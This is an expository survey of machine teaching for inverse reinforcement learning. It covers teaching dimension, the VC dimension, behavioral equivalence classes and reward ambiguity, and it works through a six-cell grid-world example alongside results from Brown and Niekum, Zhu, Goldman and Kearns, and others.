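# Teaching Reward Functions with Few Demonstrations: Teaching Dimension and Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learners

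## Inverse reinforcement learning and the idea of a teacher who chooses the examples

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what an agent wants from its behavior. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, a rule that gives every situation a number, and an algorithm searches for the behavior that collects the most reward. An IRL algorithm instead starts from examples of behavior and looks for a reward function that would make this behavior optimal, or at least likely. Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998, and Andrew Ng and Russell published the first algorithms for it in 2000.

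One motive for inverse reinforcement learning is that reward functions are hard to write. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the example of highway driving, where a driver trades off speed, following distance, lane choice, distance from pedestrians and other factors. Although Abbeel and Ng could drive, they did not believe they could confidently weight these factors. Demonstrating is easier. Copying the demonstrated movements would not be enough, because traffic differs on every trip, but a learner that has the reward can work out what to do in traffic it was never shown.

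Most IRL research treats the demonstrations as given. Algorithmic teaching theory, which developed around classification problems, instead studies a teacher who already knows the right answer and picks examples so that the learner reaches it after as few as possible. Cakmak and Lopes (2012), in *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks*, extended the idea to tasks that unfold over many steps. In their example, a teacher wants an agent to prefer roads through green areas on its way to a target, and can start the demonstration at any of three places. All three demonstrations show correct behavior, but the learner can infer more from some than from others. From the first place, the green road competes with another road, so taking it shows the preference. From the second, the learner finds out nothing, and from the third, it finds out only that one length of road is better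 than another.

The *teacher* knows the target reward and chooses what to show. The *learner* infers a reward from what it sees and then uses it to choose actions. A *demonstration* is either a single state-action pair (a situation and what the teacher did in it) or a whole trajectory of such pairs. These two units can give very different counts, so a number of demonstrations is hard to interpret unless the unit is stated.

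### A grid world with six cells

The standard model of step-by-step decision-making is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states, actions, transition probabilities for each next state given the current state and action, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

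Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use an example small enough to work through by hand. It is a grid of six cells in two rows of three. The upper left cell is the exit, where the episode ends. The top middle cell is shaded, and the other five, including the exit, are white. The agent can move up, down, left or right, and each move succeeds, except that a move into the outer wall leaves the agent where it was. The discount factor is 0.9.

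A policy π is a rule for choosing actions in each state. Its value from a starting state is the expected discounted total of the rewards it collects, R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) and so on. Nearly all the work on teaching rewards assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features, R(s) = w·φ(s), where φ(s) lists the features of state s and w is the vector of reward weights. The grid has two features, "white" and "shaded", so w has two entries. Brown and Niekum call the assumption unrestrictive because a feature can be any function of the state, however complicated. Even so, the features must capture everything the teacher cares about.

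Suppose the teacher's true weights w* are −1 for a white cell and −4 for a shaded one, so every step carries a penalty, which is four times as large in the shaded cell. The two sensible routes out of the top right cell go straight left through the shaded cell or down and around it along the bottom row. To compare them, we need each route's feature counts, μ = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …], which are the expected discounted totals of each feature. The value of a policy is then w·μ.

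| Route from the top right cell | White count | Shaded count | Value under w* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight through | 1.81 | 0.90 | −5.41 |
| Around the bottom | 4.095 | 0 | −4.095 |

The detour wins. Now take a learner that has inferred weights of −1 and −2. It has the signs and the order right, but by its own weights the straight route is worth −3.61 against −4.095 for the detour, so it goes straight through. Policy loss is the price of this mistake in the teacher's terms:

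Loss(w*, ŵ) = w*·(μ of the teacher's policy − μ of the learner's policy),

where ŵ stands for the learner's weights. Starting from the top right cell, the loss here is 5.41 − 4.095, or about 1.3. A learner with weights of −1 and −3 would also be wrong about w*, yet it would take the detour and lose nothing. Many reward functions lead to the same best behavior, and this is why the theory usually scores a learner by policy loss and seldom by the distance between ŵ and w*.

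### What the learner does with a demonstration

The basic inference is short. If a competent teacher takes action a in state s, then a must be at least as good there as any alternative b. In terms of feature counts, as Cakmak and Lopes write it,

w·(μ(s,a) − μ(s,b)) ≥ 0 for every b,

where μ(s,a) is the feature counts from taking a in s and following the teacher's policy afterwards. Each such inequality cuts the space of possible weights in two and discards one side.

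In the grid, let the teacher start at the top right and go down. The alternative of going left gives the inequality

(1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴)·w_white ≥ (1 + γ²)·w_white + γ·w_shaded.

Cancelling the terms the two sides share and dividing by γ leaves (1 + γ² + γ³)·w_white ≥ w_shaded, or 2.539·w_white ≥ w_shaded. The teacher could also have bumped into the wall and stayed put for a step. If w_white were positive, that delay would have earned more reward, so w_white must be zero or negative. Together the two inequalities mean that steps are penalized and that the shaded cell's penalty is at least 2.539 times a white cell's. Unless every weight is zero, any weights that satisfy both inequalities produce the teacher's behavior everywhere in the grid. The first state-action pair of a single trajectory is therefore enough to teach that behavior.

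If the teacher had started at the bottom middle cell and gone left and up to the exit, the learner could have concluded only that steps are not rewarding and that shaded cells are no better than white ones. Weights of −1 and −2 are consistent with both conclusions, and they lead to the loss of 1.3.

With inequalities like these, a single mistake by the teacher can rule out the true reward. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) therefore replaces them with probabilities. The learner starts with a prior distribution over reward functions and treats each observed action as evidence, with the likelihood P(a | s, R) = exp(αQ\*(s,a)) / Σ_b exp(αQ\*(s,b)), where Q\*(s,a) is the value under R of taking a in s and acting optimally afterwards. This softmax makes better actions more probable, and a larger α means the learner has more confidence in the teacher's competence.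 Under the true weights above, going down from the top right cell has a probability of about 42% if α is 1 and about 90% if α is 5. The learner multiplies the prior by the likelihoods of all observed pairs and normalizes to get a posterior distribution over rewards. Brown and Niekum prove that as α grows without limit, only rewards that satisfy every inequality keep any likelihood, so the inequalities are a limiting case of this model. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) still combines a linear reward and discounted feature counts with a softmax over actions. The likelihood is conditional on the state, so it accounts for what the teacher did at the top right cell but not for the teacher's choice to start there.

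Maximum-entropy IRL starts from feature counts. Since value equals w·μ, a learner whose feature counts match the teacher's earns the same value whatever the true weights are. Abbeel and Ng built an algorithm on this fact that does not need to recover the reward. But many different mixtures of behavior can have the same feature counts. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the distribution over trajectories with the highest entropy, which adds no preference beyond what the matching requires. When actions have deterministic outcomes, the probability of a trajectory is proportional to exp(w·f), where f is the sum of the features along it. The learner fits w by comparing the demonstrated feature counts with those its current weights predict, raising a weight when the demonstrated count is higher and lowering it when the count is lower,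 until the two match. This model differs from the action-by-action softmax when routes branch. If three equally good routes connect two places and two of them share their first stretch of road, the maximum-entropy model gives each route a probability of one third, while the softmax over actions gives the separate route one half and the other two one quarter each. In Ziebart and colleagues' test on held-out taxi trips in Pittsburgh, the best route under their model overlapped with the driver's actual route for 78.8% of the distance, against 77.3% for the action-level model, a small but statistically significant advantage. According to *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), later versions of the method scaled to simulated robot control, which Bayesian IRL had not.

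### Random examples, questions and a teacher

The usual illustration of how much choosing the examples can reduce the number needed does not involve MDPs. A learner has to locate a threshold between 0 and 1 from labeled points. Points below the threshold are labeled "negative", points at or above it are labeled "positive", and every label is correct. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) compares three ways of supplying these points.

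If the points arrive at random, n of them lie about 1/n apart, and the threshold can be anywhere between the highest negative and the lowest positive. The number of examples needed to get within ε of it therefore grows like 1/ε, or around 1,000 for an error of 0.001. A learner that can ask for the label of any point can halve the remaining interval each time by asking about its middle, so the number of questions grows only like log(1/ε), and about 10 suffice for the same error. A teacher who knows the threshold needs two examples for any ε. For a threshold of 0.3, the teacher shows 0.2995 as a negative and 0.3005 as a positive, and any learner that respects the labels must end up within 0.001. *Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family* (2013) explains that the learner that asks questions needs more examples because it has to explore to find the boundary, which the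 teacher can show it directly.

The two examples contain more information than their number suggests. The teacher has to state each one to three or four decimal places, which takes about as much information as the threshold itself, or ten yes-or-no answers. The measure used in the theory is the number of examples, which falls from 1,000 to 2.

Abbeel and Ng analyze learning from demonstrations that are sampled from the expert rather than chosen by a teacher. With k features, they prove that 2k/(ε(1−γ))² · log(2k/δ) trajectories are enough for their algorithm to come within ε of the expert's value with probability at least 1 − δ. With two features, a discount factor of 0.9, an ε of 0.25 and 95% confidence, that is roughly 28,000 trajectories, assuming weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1. Because this worst-case guarantee covers every environment and every such reward, comparing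 it with the single trajectory in the grid world would greatly exaggerate the benefit of teaching. It is fairer to compare random and chosen starts within the grid world. If the starting cell is random among the five that are not the exit, the informative start at the top right comes up one time in five, so a learner would need five trajectories on average where a teacher needs one. The size of the saving depends on how rare the informative situations are.

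### The machine teaching problem

Zhu (2015), in *Machine Teaching*, put the general problem in one line: given a learning algorithm and a target model, find the best training set. Zhu and colleagues later wrote it as a constrained optimization:

minimize TeachingCost(D)
subject to TeachingRisk(θ̂) ≤ ε and θ̂ = MachineLearning(D).

Here D is the set of examples, θ̂ is what the learner infers from them, and the teaching risk measures how far θ̂ is from the teacher's target. The cost is often just the number of examples, but it could also include the effort each one requires of a human student. If ε is zero, the cost is the number of examples, and the learner keeps every hypothesis consistent with them, then the minimum cost is the target's teaching dimension, the oldest measure in the field.

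The last condition makes the teacher's knowledge of the learner part of the problem. Zhu and colleagues show this with a learner that fits a line y = θx through the origin. An ordinary least-squares learner needs one point on the line. A ridge regression learner shrinks its estimate toward zero, so it gets the slope wrong from the same point. If the true slope and the shrinkage parameter are both 1, the point (1, 1) produces an estimate of 0.5, and the teacher has to show a point off the line, such as (1, 2), for the learner to arrive at 1. A learner with a shrinkage parameter of 2 would estimate a slope of two thirds from (1, 2).

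Brown and Niekum apply the template to IRL. D becomes a set of demonstrations, the learning algorithm becomes an IRL algorithm, the risk becomes policy loss, and the cost is the number of demonstrations, counted as either state-action pairs or trajectories. Their teacher cannot show anything like the point off the line, because every demonstration has to follow the optimal policy. The teacher can choose which states to show and, where several actions are equally good, which of them to take.

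In all of these versions, the teacher knows the target model before teaching starts. Zhu and colleagues consider the objection that someone who already has the model has no need to learn it, and reply that having it is different from conveying it to a learner. A geologist, for example, knows where the boundary between igneous and sedimentary rocks lies but can convey it to students only by choosing specimens. They also describe teaching as a coding problem in which the target is the message, the examples are the code words, and the learning algorithm is a fixed decoder. The theory therefore measures the difficulty of communicating a target rather than discovering it. Because the mathematics doesn't depend on whether the target is a good one, an attacker who plants examples in a spam filter's training data to teach it a target of the attacker's choosing faces the same optimization problem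 as the geologist.

The distinction matters more for rewards than for thresholds. Abbeel and Ng could drive but could not write down the reward weights, and a person in that position cannot compute the policy loss in Brown and Niekum's constraint. Zhu and colleagues allow for a teacher who knows exactly how the finished model should behave but has no formula for it, such as someone who can pick out the right passages in any web document but could not program the rule. Such a teacher can still use judgment to choose informative examples. But to be sure of having found the smallest set, a teacher of rewards would need either the weights or the best action in every state, including states the teacher has never been in.

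## Teaching dimension: how many examples single out one hypothesis

Two pairs of researchers independently defined the smallest number of examples a teacher needs. Both worked with classification, where each hypothesis in a class labels every instance as positive or negative, and one of the hypotheses is the target. The teacher shows instances with the target's labels. The hypotheses that agree with all the examples so far make up the learner's *version space*, and a *teaching set* is a set of examples that leaves only the target in it. Shinohara and Miyano (1990), in *Teachability in Computational Learning*, called such a set a key. Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, introduced the name *teaching dimension* (TD) for the measure

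TD(C) = max over targets c in C of (size of the smallest teaching set for c).

The teacher may choose a different set of examples for each target, but the teaching dimension of the class is the number needed for the hardest target. Some later papers also use the term for the number of examples that a single target needs.

This definition does not depend on the learning algorithm. If only one hypothesis fits the examples, every learner whose conclusions fit its examples must arrive at it, however it chooses between candidates. Goldman and Kearns required teaching to work for all such learners to stop a teacher and learner from agreeing on a code. As a result, the teacher also does not need to know how the learner works.

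### Three classes

*The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (Liu and Zhu, 2016) illustrates the definition with thresholds on the whole numbers from 1 to 10. There are eleven thresholds, including one that makes every number positive and one that makes every number negative. To teach that the positives start at 9, the teacher shows 8 as a negative and 9 as a positive. The two extreme thresholds need only one example each. The teaching dimension is therefore 2, and it would still be 2 with a million numbers.

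Next, suppose the hypotheses are all 2^m subsets of a domain of m points, and each subset labels its members positive and the other points negative. If the teacher leaves out any point, two subsets that differ only at that point remain in the version space, so every target needs all m examples. A learner that considers every labeling possible cannot generalize to points it hasn't seen, so choosing the examples well does not reduce the number needed.

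*Optimal Collusion-Free Teaching* (Kirkpatrick, Simon and Zilles, 2019) describes a class that lies between these two. It consists of the empty set and the m singletons, the subsets with exactly one member. The teacher can identify a singleton with one example, its member labeled positive. The empty set has no positive examples, and each negative example rules out only one singleton, so the teacher must show all m points as negatives.

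The teaching dimension of this class is m, although m of its m + 1 hypotheses need only one example each and the average is below 2. Goldman and Kearns note that no class with the same number of hypotheses can have a larger teaching dimension, because a teacher can always rule out each of the m wrong hypotheses with one example. Removing the empty set lowers the teaching dimension to 1. Simon (2025) writes in *RTD-Conjecture and Concept Classes Induced by Graphs* that the original definition gives "intolerably large" values even for very simple classes, and that later researchers therefore proposed recursive, preference-based and no-clash variants.

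### What the VC dimension measures

The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is the standard measure for learning from random examples. A class *shatters* a set of points if it contains a hypothesis for every possible labeling of those points. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set the class shatters. It governs how many random examples a learner needs to be approximately right with high probability, whatever distribution the examples come from.

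Thresholds have a VC dimension of 1. They shatter any single point but no pair, since no threshold makes the lower number positive and the higher one negative. The singleton class also has a VC dimension of 1, because shattering a pair requires a hypothesis that makes both points positive, and each singleton hypothesis has only one positive.

| Class | Hypotheses | Easiest target | Hardest target (TD) | VC dimension |
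|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds on 1 to 10 | 11 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| All subsets of m points | 2^m | m | m | m |
| Empty set and singletons | m + 1 | 1 | m | 1 |
| Goldman and Kearns's numbered class | n | 1 | 1 | log₂ n |

The last row shows the opposite gap. For n = 8, Goldman and Kearns's construction has eight hypotheses over eleven points. Each hypothesis labels exactly one of the first eight points positive, a different point for each hypothesis, and its labels on the other three points are its number in binary. One positive example therefore identifies any hypothesis, so the teaching dimension is 1. The VC dimension is 3 because the eight hypotheses produce every possible labeling of the last three points.

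In the singleton class, a teacher seems to do worse than chance. Suppose there are a million points and a learner that guesses the empty set until it sees a positive example. About 300 random examples give this learner a 95% chance of an error rate of at most 1%, and the number would be the same for a billion points. If the target's only member comes up more than 1% of the time, 300 draws will probably include it. If it is rarer, missing it keeps the error rate within 1%. The teaching dimension, however, is a million. Shinohara and Miyano proved a similar result for a nearly identical class of binary strings of length up to n. The number of random examples needed grows only polynomially with n, but teaching every consistent learner takes 2^(n+1) − 2 examples. They suggested that natural examples are more useful here than any polynomial number that a teacher selects.

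The comparison is uneven, though, because the learner with random examples may make small errors, while the teaching dimension requires the learner to identify the target exactly. The teaching examples must also work for every consistent learner, including one that always guesses a singleton that no example has tested yet.

Goldman and Kearns found some relations between the teaching dimension and the VC dimension. For a finite class C with VC dimension v, TD(C) ≤ v + |C| − 2^v. This bound is exact for the subsets and for the singletons, but for the eleven thresholds it gives 10, while the teaching dimension is 2. In the other direction, v is at most log₂|C| times TD(C). The teaching dimension is more firmly connected to learning by asking for labels. Any series of questions that identifies the target is a teaching set, so in the worst case a learner must ask at least TD(C) questions.

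### Any consistent learner, or one known algorithm

The number of examples needed to rule out every alternative hypothesis can be very different from the number needed to steer a particular learning algorithm to the target. Liu and Zhu write the second number as TD(h\*, A), where h\* is the target and A is the algorithm. On the real line, two examples can pin a threshold down as closely as the teacher likes, but no finite set singles out exactly 0.3, so the teaching dimension in the first sense is infinite. But if the teacher knows that the learner puts its boundary midway between the two nearest examples with opposite labels, a negative example at 0.2 and a positive one at 0.4 teach 0.3 exactly. A different consistent learner, which puts the boundary at the lowest positive example, would conclude 0.4 from the same pair.

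Liu and Zhu worked out this quantity for several common algorithms. One is a linear support vector machine (SVM), which labels a point x by the sign of θ·x. In its simplest form, without a constant term, it chooses the weights θ that minimize

Σᵢ max(1 − yᵢ θ·xᵢ, 0) + (λ/2)‖θ‖²,

where each label yᵢ is +1 or −1. The sum penalizes examples that θ gets wrong or only narrowly right. The last term pulls θ toward zero with strength λ, as in ridge regression. Liu and Zhu prove that the smallest training set from which this learner obtains exactly θ\* has λ‖θ\*‖² examples, rounded up to a whole number.

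This is because the examples must cancel a pull of size λ‖θ\*‖², measured along θ\*, for the learner to settle at θ\*. Each example can push back by at most 1, since it stops pushing once the learner classifies it correctly with a margin above 1. If λ is 0.1 and θ\* is (3, 4), the pull is 2.5, so the teacher needs three examples. Three copies of the positive point (0.1, 0.133) are enough. Repeating an example would not help a learner that only keeps track of its version space, but here each copy adds to the push.

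Often the teacher only needs the learner to get the labels right. Multiplying θ by a positive number changes no label, and one positive example in the direction of (3, 4) makes the learner's weights point that way. For an SVM with a constant term, two examples are enough to teach the boundary in any number of dimensions d, although Liu and Zhu note that the VC dimension of such classifiers is d + 1.

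As with ridge regression, a teacher who is wrong about λ does not teach the exact weights. If λ were really 0.2, the three copies would produce (1.5, 2), though the labels would still be correct because the weights would point in the right direction. The earlier inequalities on reward weights belong to the first question. If every set of weights that satisfies them leads to the teacher's behavior, the demonstrations work for any learner whose weights satisfy them. For a maximum-entropy learner, which fits particular weights, a teacher would also have to consider the fitting procedure.

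### Policies as hypotheses

A policy that picks one action in each state maps states to actions, just as a classifier maps instances to labels. A demonstrated state-action pair is then a labeled example, with the state as the instance and the action as its label.

*Optimally Teaching a Linear Behavior Cloning Agent* (Bharti, Wright and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to a learner that copies a policy without inferring a reward. In the paper's game, a board has six slots, each of which is empty or holds one of four kinds of diamond. The rule is to pick the diamond with the most edges or, in a tie, the one farthest to the right. There are 15,624 possible boards. If the learner considered every function from boards to slots possible, the teacher would have to show every board, as with the subsets of m points.

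Bharti and colleagues' learner instead assumes that the right choice has the highest value of w₁ × (slot number) + w₂ × (number of edges), and two boards are enough to teach it. On one board, two diamonds tie for the most edges and the teacher picks the one on the right, so w₁ must be positive. On the other, the teacher picks a square in slot 1 over a triangle in slot 6, so one extra edge must outweigh five slots, or w₂ > 5w₁. Any weights that meet both conditions give the right choice on every board. The learner and teacher must use the same two features from the start, and the examples convey only the features' relative importance.

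An inverse reinforcement learner restricts its hypotheses in another way. It considers only policies that are optimal for some reward in its family, so its class depends on the environment as well as on the features. The six-cell grid makes a small example. Suppose the learner already knows that each white cell costs 1 and that the shaded cell costs between 0.5 and 10. Apart from ties, only three kinds of behavior are then optimal:

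- If the shaded cell costs less than 1, the agent cuts through it from both the top right and the bottom middle.
- If it costs between 1 and 2.539, the agent cuts through only from the top right, where the detour is long.
- If it costs more, the agent goes around from both cells.

This is a threshold class again. One pair, up from the bottom middle, identifies the first behavior, and one pair, down from the top right, identifies the third. The middle behavior needs two pairs, left from the top right and left from the bottom middle, so the teaching dimension is 2. The teacher with a shaded cost of 4 needs only one pair because that cost produces a behavior at one end of the range. With a cost of 2, which produces the middle behavior, the same teacher would need two.

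The singleton problem can arise with rewards too. Suppose a delivery robot works in a building with m corridors, and its owner either wants it to avoid exactly one corridor or doesn't mind which ones it uses. The owner can teach the robot to avoid a corridor with one demonstration, a detour around that corridor when going through it would have been shorter. But to teach the robot that no corridor is forbidden, the owner has to demonstrate going through all m of them, unless the robot already assumes this by default.

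That count is in state-action pairs. A trajectory groups pairs that the teacher cannot separate, which can help or hinder teaching. If each delivery passes through ten corridors, ten trajectories could cover a hundred of them. In the grid, however, no single trajectory of the middle behavior includes both informative pairs, so the teacher has to give two trajectories, containing four pairs in all, to show those two.

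In classification theory, the teacher can usually show any instance. In an MDP, a teacher who must follow the optimal policy can show only the states that policy reaches from the available starting points. If every episode in the grid started at the bottom middle, the teacher could never demonstrate the choice at the top right. The learner's version space would still contain some wrong policies, but they would lose no reward as long as episodes kept starting at the bottom middle.

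*Dynamic Teaching in Sequential Decision Making Environments* (Walsh, 2012) extends the teaching dimension to sequences of states in an MDP and argues that even an optimal policy is often a poor demonstration. Walsh's teacher can follow different policies to teach different parts of the environment. Reaching the right states is even harder for a teacher who can only give rewards, because the learner chooses its own actions and the teacher has to use rewards to lead it to a state before teaching it what to do there. *The Sample Complexity of Teaching-by-Reinforcement on Q-Learning* (2020) studies this case for Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action from the rewards it receives.

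## What counts as having taught a reward

No set of demonstrations can single out one reward function the way a teaching set singles out one classifier, because any behavior is optimal under infinitely many reward functions. Ng and Russell (2000) called this problem degeneracy in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A teacher therefore has to decide which differences between rewards matter before counting demonstrations.

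### Rewards that lead to the same behavior

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change how policies rank. In the six-cell grid, weights of −2 and −8 produce the same routes as the teacher's −1 and −4. If every reward is zero, all policies earn the same, so every policy is optimal, including the teacher's. A learner that only checks whether a reward is consistent with the demonstrations could therefore always choose zero rewards everywhere.

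Adding a constant c to every reward doesn't change which policies are best if episodes never end, since every policy gains the same total, c/(1−γ). In the grid, however, the agent can end the episode by going to the exit, so the constant can change its best route. Adding 2 to both weights gives 1 and −2, and the agent then does best by never exiting. Subtracting 1 gives −2 and −5, and the detour's extra steps then lower the total reward so much that the agent does better by cutting through the shaded cell. Only constants between about −0.95 and 1 leave the routes unchanged.

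Potential-based shaping is a less obvious change. It assigns each state s an arbitrary number Φ(s), called its potential, with zero for terminal states, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′. Suppose the bottom middle cell has a potential of 1 and every other cell 0. The agent gets a bonus of 0.9 for entering that cell and loses 1 for leaving it. The loss comes one step later, when discounting has reduced it to 0.9, so the two amounts cancel. Over a whole trajectory, the potentials cancel in this way except that of the starting state, which is the same for every route from there. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that shaping preserves the optimal policies in every MDP.

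Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out all the changes that preserve the optimal policies of a given MDP. Choose any new value Ψ(s) for each state. Then choose rewards R such that

E[R(s,a,s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s) for every s and a,

with equality exactly when a was optimal in s under the old reward. The optimal actions stay optimal, and every other action can fall short by any amount. This allows more than scaling and shaping do. Weights of −1 and −3 are neither a rescaled nor a shaped version of −1 and −4, yet they produce the same behavior in the grid. A learner that sees only optimal trajectories knows even less. In states that these trajectories never visit, the reward is almost unconstrained, as long as it doesn't make going there attractive.

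A teacher who makes mistakes can reveal more about the reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the teacher follows the softmax model of Bayesian IRL and the learner knows the confidence parameter α, the action probabilities determine the reward, including its scale, up to shaping and shifts of reward between the possible outcomes of one action. In the grid, the log-odds of going down rather than left from the top right are 0.9α(2.539·w_white − w_shaded), or about 1.3 for the true weights when α is 1. The frequency of a mistake shows how much reward it loses. But the proof assumes unlimited data, and a small teaching set can't repeat the same choice often enough to estimate that frequency.

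### Exact reward, equivalent reward or low loss

Brown and Niekum reject the goal of teaching the exact reward as naive, because optimal demonstrations can't achieve it. The two weaker goals are to teach any reward that makes the teacher's policy optimal, or any reward that leads to a low policy loss.

Which one is good enough depends on what the learner will do with the reward. Skalse and colleagues compare how much ambiguity a data source leaves with how much an application can tolerate. An agent that only has to find an optimal policy in the grid can confuse −3 with −4 for the shaded cell and still succeed. But if the detour were two steps longer, an agent with −3 would cut through the cell and one with −4 would go around it, so a reward meant for several environments has to be taught more precisely.

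Low policy loss does not even require a correct reward, since matching the teacher's feature counts is enough. Abbeel and Ng show that an approximate match also works. If the learner's feature counts are within a distance ε of the teacher's, and the absolute values of the true weights sum to at most 1, then

|w\*·μ(learner) − w\*·μ(teacher)| ≤ ‖w\*‖ · ‖μ(learner) − μ(teacher)‖ ≤ ε.

A learner can also do well with weights that make the wrong policy optimal. Suppose the true shaded weight were −2.6, just low enough for the detour to be worthwhile. A learner with weights −1 and −2.5 would cut through the shaded cell from the top right but lose only about 0.055.

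Brown and Niekum try to reach zero policy loss by targeting the set of rewards that make the teacher's policy optimal. They use this set because a teacher can describe it exactly.

### From one choice to a half-space

When the teacher takes action a in state s although b was also available, the learner infers, as before, that

w·(μ(s,a) − μ(s,b)) ≥ 0.

The weights that make the left side zero form a line through the origin if there are two features, and a plane through the origin if there are three. The weights that satisfy the inequality form a half-space on one side of this boundary, so the inequality is a half-space constraint.

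The *behavioral equivalence class* (BEC) of a policy π is the set of all weights under which π is optimal:

BEC(π) = {w : π is optimal for the reward w·φ(s)}.

Brown and Niekum credit Ng and Russell with the proof that a policy π's behavioral equivalence class is the intersection of half-spaces, one for each combination of a state, an optimal action there and an alternative action. The class for a set of demonstrations D, written BEC(D|π), uses only the half-spaces from the state-action pairs in D, so it is either larger than the policy's class or equal to it. When the two are equal, no further demonstration of π can shrink BEC(D|π).

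All the boundaries pass through the origin, so the class is a cone. If it contains w, it also contains every positive multiple of w, and it always contains the zero vector. The features remove much of the other ambiguity. For example, a learner that can only distinguish white cells from shaded ones cannot represent the bonus for entering the bottom middle cell.

### The six-cell grid in full

The teacher's policy takes the detour from the top right and moves left from the shaded cell. Its feature counts, written as (white, shaded), are (1, 0) from the exit, (1.9, 0) from the bottom left, (2.71, 0) from the bottom middle, (3.439, 0) from the bottom right, (4.095, 0) from the top right, and (0.9, 1) from the shaded cell.

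The agent collects the current cell's reward whatever it does next, so comparing two actions means comparing the cells they lead to. At the top right, the difference between down and left is (3.439, 0) − (0.9, 1) = (2.539, −1), the constraint already derived for that choice. Each of the five cells has three alternatives to the teacher's action, so there are fifteen comparisons.

| Cell | Teacher's action | Constraints from the three alternatives |
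|---|---|---|
| Bottom left | Up | w_white ≤ 0, three times |
| Bottom middle | Left | w_white ≤ 0, twice; w_shaded ≤ w_white |
| Bottom right | Left | w_white ≤ 0, three times |
| Top right | Down | w_white ≤ 0, twice; w_shaded ≤ 2.539·w_white |
| Shaded | Left | w_white ≤ 0, twice; w_shaded ≤ 0.1·w_white |

Twelve of the fifteen are the same constraint. Since w_white cannot be positive, 2.539·w_white is the lowest of the three upper limits on w_shaded, and the other two are redundant. The policy's class is therefore

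w_white ≤ 0 and w_shaded ≤ 2.539·w_white.

The number 2.539 is 1 + 0.81 + 0.729, with one term for each of the three extra white cells on the detour. One of these cells replaces the shaded cell, and the other two are visited after the straight route would have ended.

Because the scale of w doesn't matter, the class can be measured as an angle. It covers 21.5 of the 360 degrees of possible directions for w. A trajectory from the top right narrows the weights to exactly this class. One from the bottom middle or the bottom right shows only that w_white ≤ 0 and w_shaded ≤ w_white, which leaves 45 degrees and allows all cells to be equally bad. One from the shaded cell leaves 84 degrees, and one from the bottom left leaves 180. All four of these trajectories together would still leave 45 degrees, so they would teach less than the single trajectory from the top right.

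These calculations assume that the learner knows how the teacher would act even in cells where it has never seen the teacher act, because the feature counts μ(s,b) describe taking b and then following the teacher's policy. For a complete policy the assumption is harmless, because if no single deviation from π is an improvement in any state, no series of deviations is either. It can matter when the learner has seen only one state-action pair. Suppose a learner has seen only the first move down from the top right and works out its own best continuation for each candidate reward. It cannot rule out weights of 1 and 0, since under them going down and then staying on white cells forever is as good as any other plan. The move into the exit at the end of the trajectory rules these weights out. So one pair is enough for a learner that knows how the teacher would continue, while one trajectory of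 four pairs is enough for both learners.

### Ties at the edge of the class

Brown and Niekum's first proposition is that any weights in BEC(π\*) give zero policy loss, as long as the reward is not the same in all states. Here π\* is the teacher's optimal policy. In the grid, this condition excludes only the zero vector, because no other weights in the class give a constant reward.

The proposition fails at the edges of the class. The weights w_white = 0 and w_shaded = −1 satisfy both inequalities and are not constant. Under them, the teacher's route from the top right is optimal because it incurs no penalty, but so is wandering among the white cells forever. Brown and Niekum assume that an optimal policy gives equal probability to all optimal actions, so at the top right the learner goes down a third of the time and otherwise bumps into one of the two walls. It keeps choosing this way in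 each cell it reaches, and its expected white count is 8.78, compared with 4.10 for the teacher. Under the true weights, it loses about 4.7. The learner with weights of −1 and −2, which are outside the class, loses only 1.3 from the same cell.

At the other edge, with weights of −1 and −2.539, the two routes from the top right tie. A learner that picks one at random loses about 0.66 on average, half of roughly 1.3.

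The class definition requires the teacher's policy to be optimal, but other policies can be optimal too. The proposition does hold if the learner breaks ties in the teacher's favor. It also holds with strict inequalities, w_white < 0 and w_shaded < 2.539·w_white, because the teacher's action is then strictly better than the alternative in all fifteen comparisons. Skalse and colleagues' class already excludes the edges, because it allows equality only for actions that were optimal under the original reward.

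More demonstrations would not help a learner that only checks the inequalities, because the teacher's behavior is optimal under the edge weights and so can't contradict them. A Bayesian learner can use the probability of the demonstrations to distinguish these weights from weights well inside the class. When α is very large, the four actions of the trajectory from the top right have a combined probability of 1/144 under weights of 0 and −1, because tied actions share the probability in each cell, but close to 1 under weights well inside the class.

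The edges have zero volume within the class, so a learner that picked weights from it at random would almost never land on one. A learner that optimizes is more likely to, because a linear program typically has its solution at a corner of the allowed region. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, warn that a solver may even return a constant reward, depending on its objective and how it breaks ties. One of their remedies is to penalize a reward unless it makes the actions that no demonstrator took worse by some positive amount.

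When the teacher uses two equally good actions in the same state, the inequality between them cannot be strict. Kim and colleagues prove a version that covers this case. If the learner picks a reward from the relative interior of the class, meaning that every inequality that can be strict is strict, then the optimal behaviors are exactly those that use only state-action pairs the teacher also uses.

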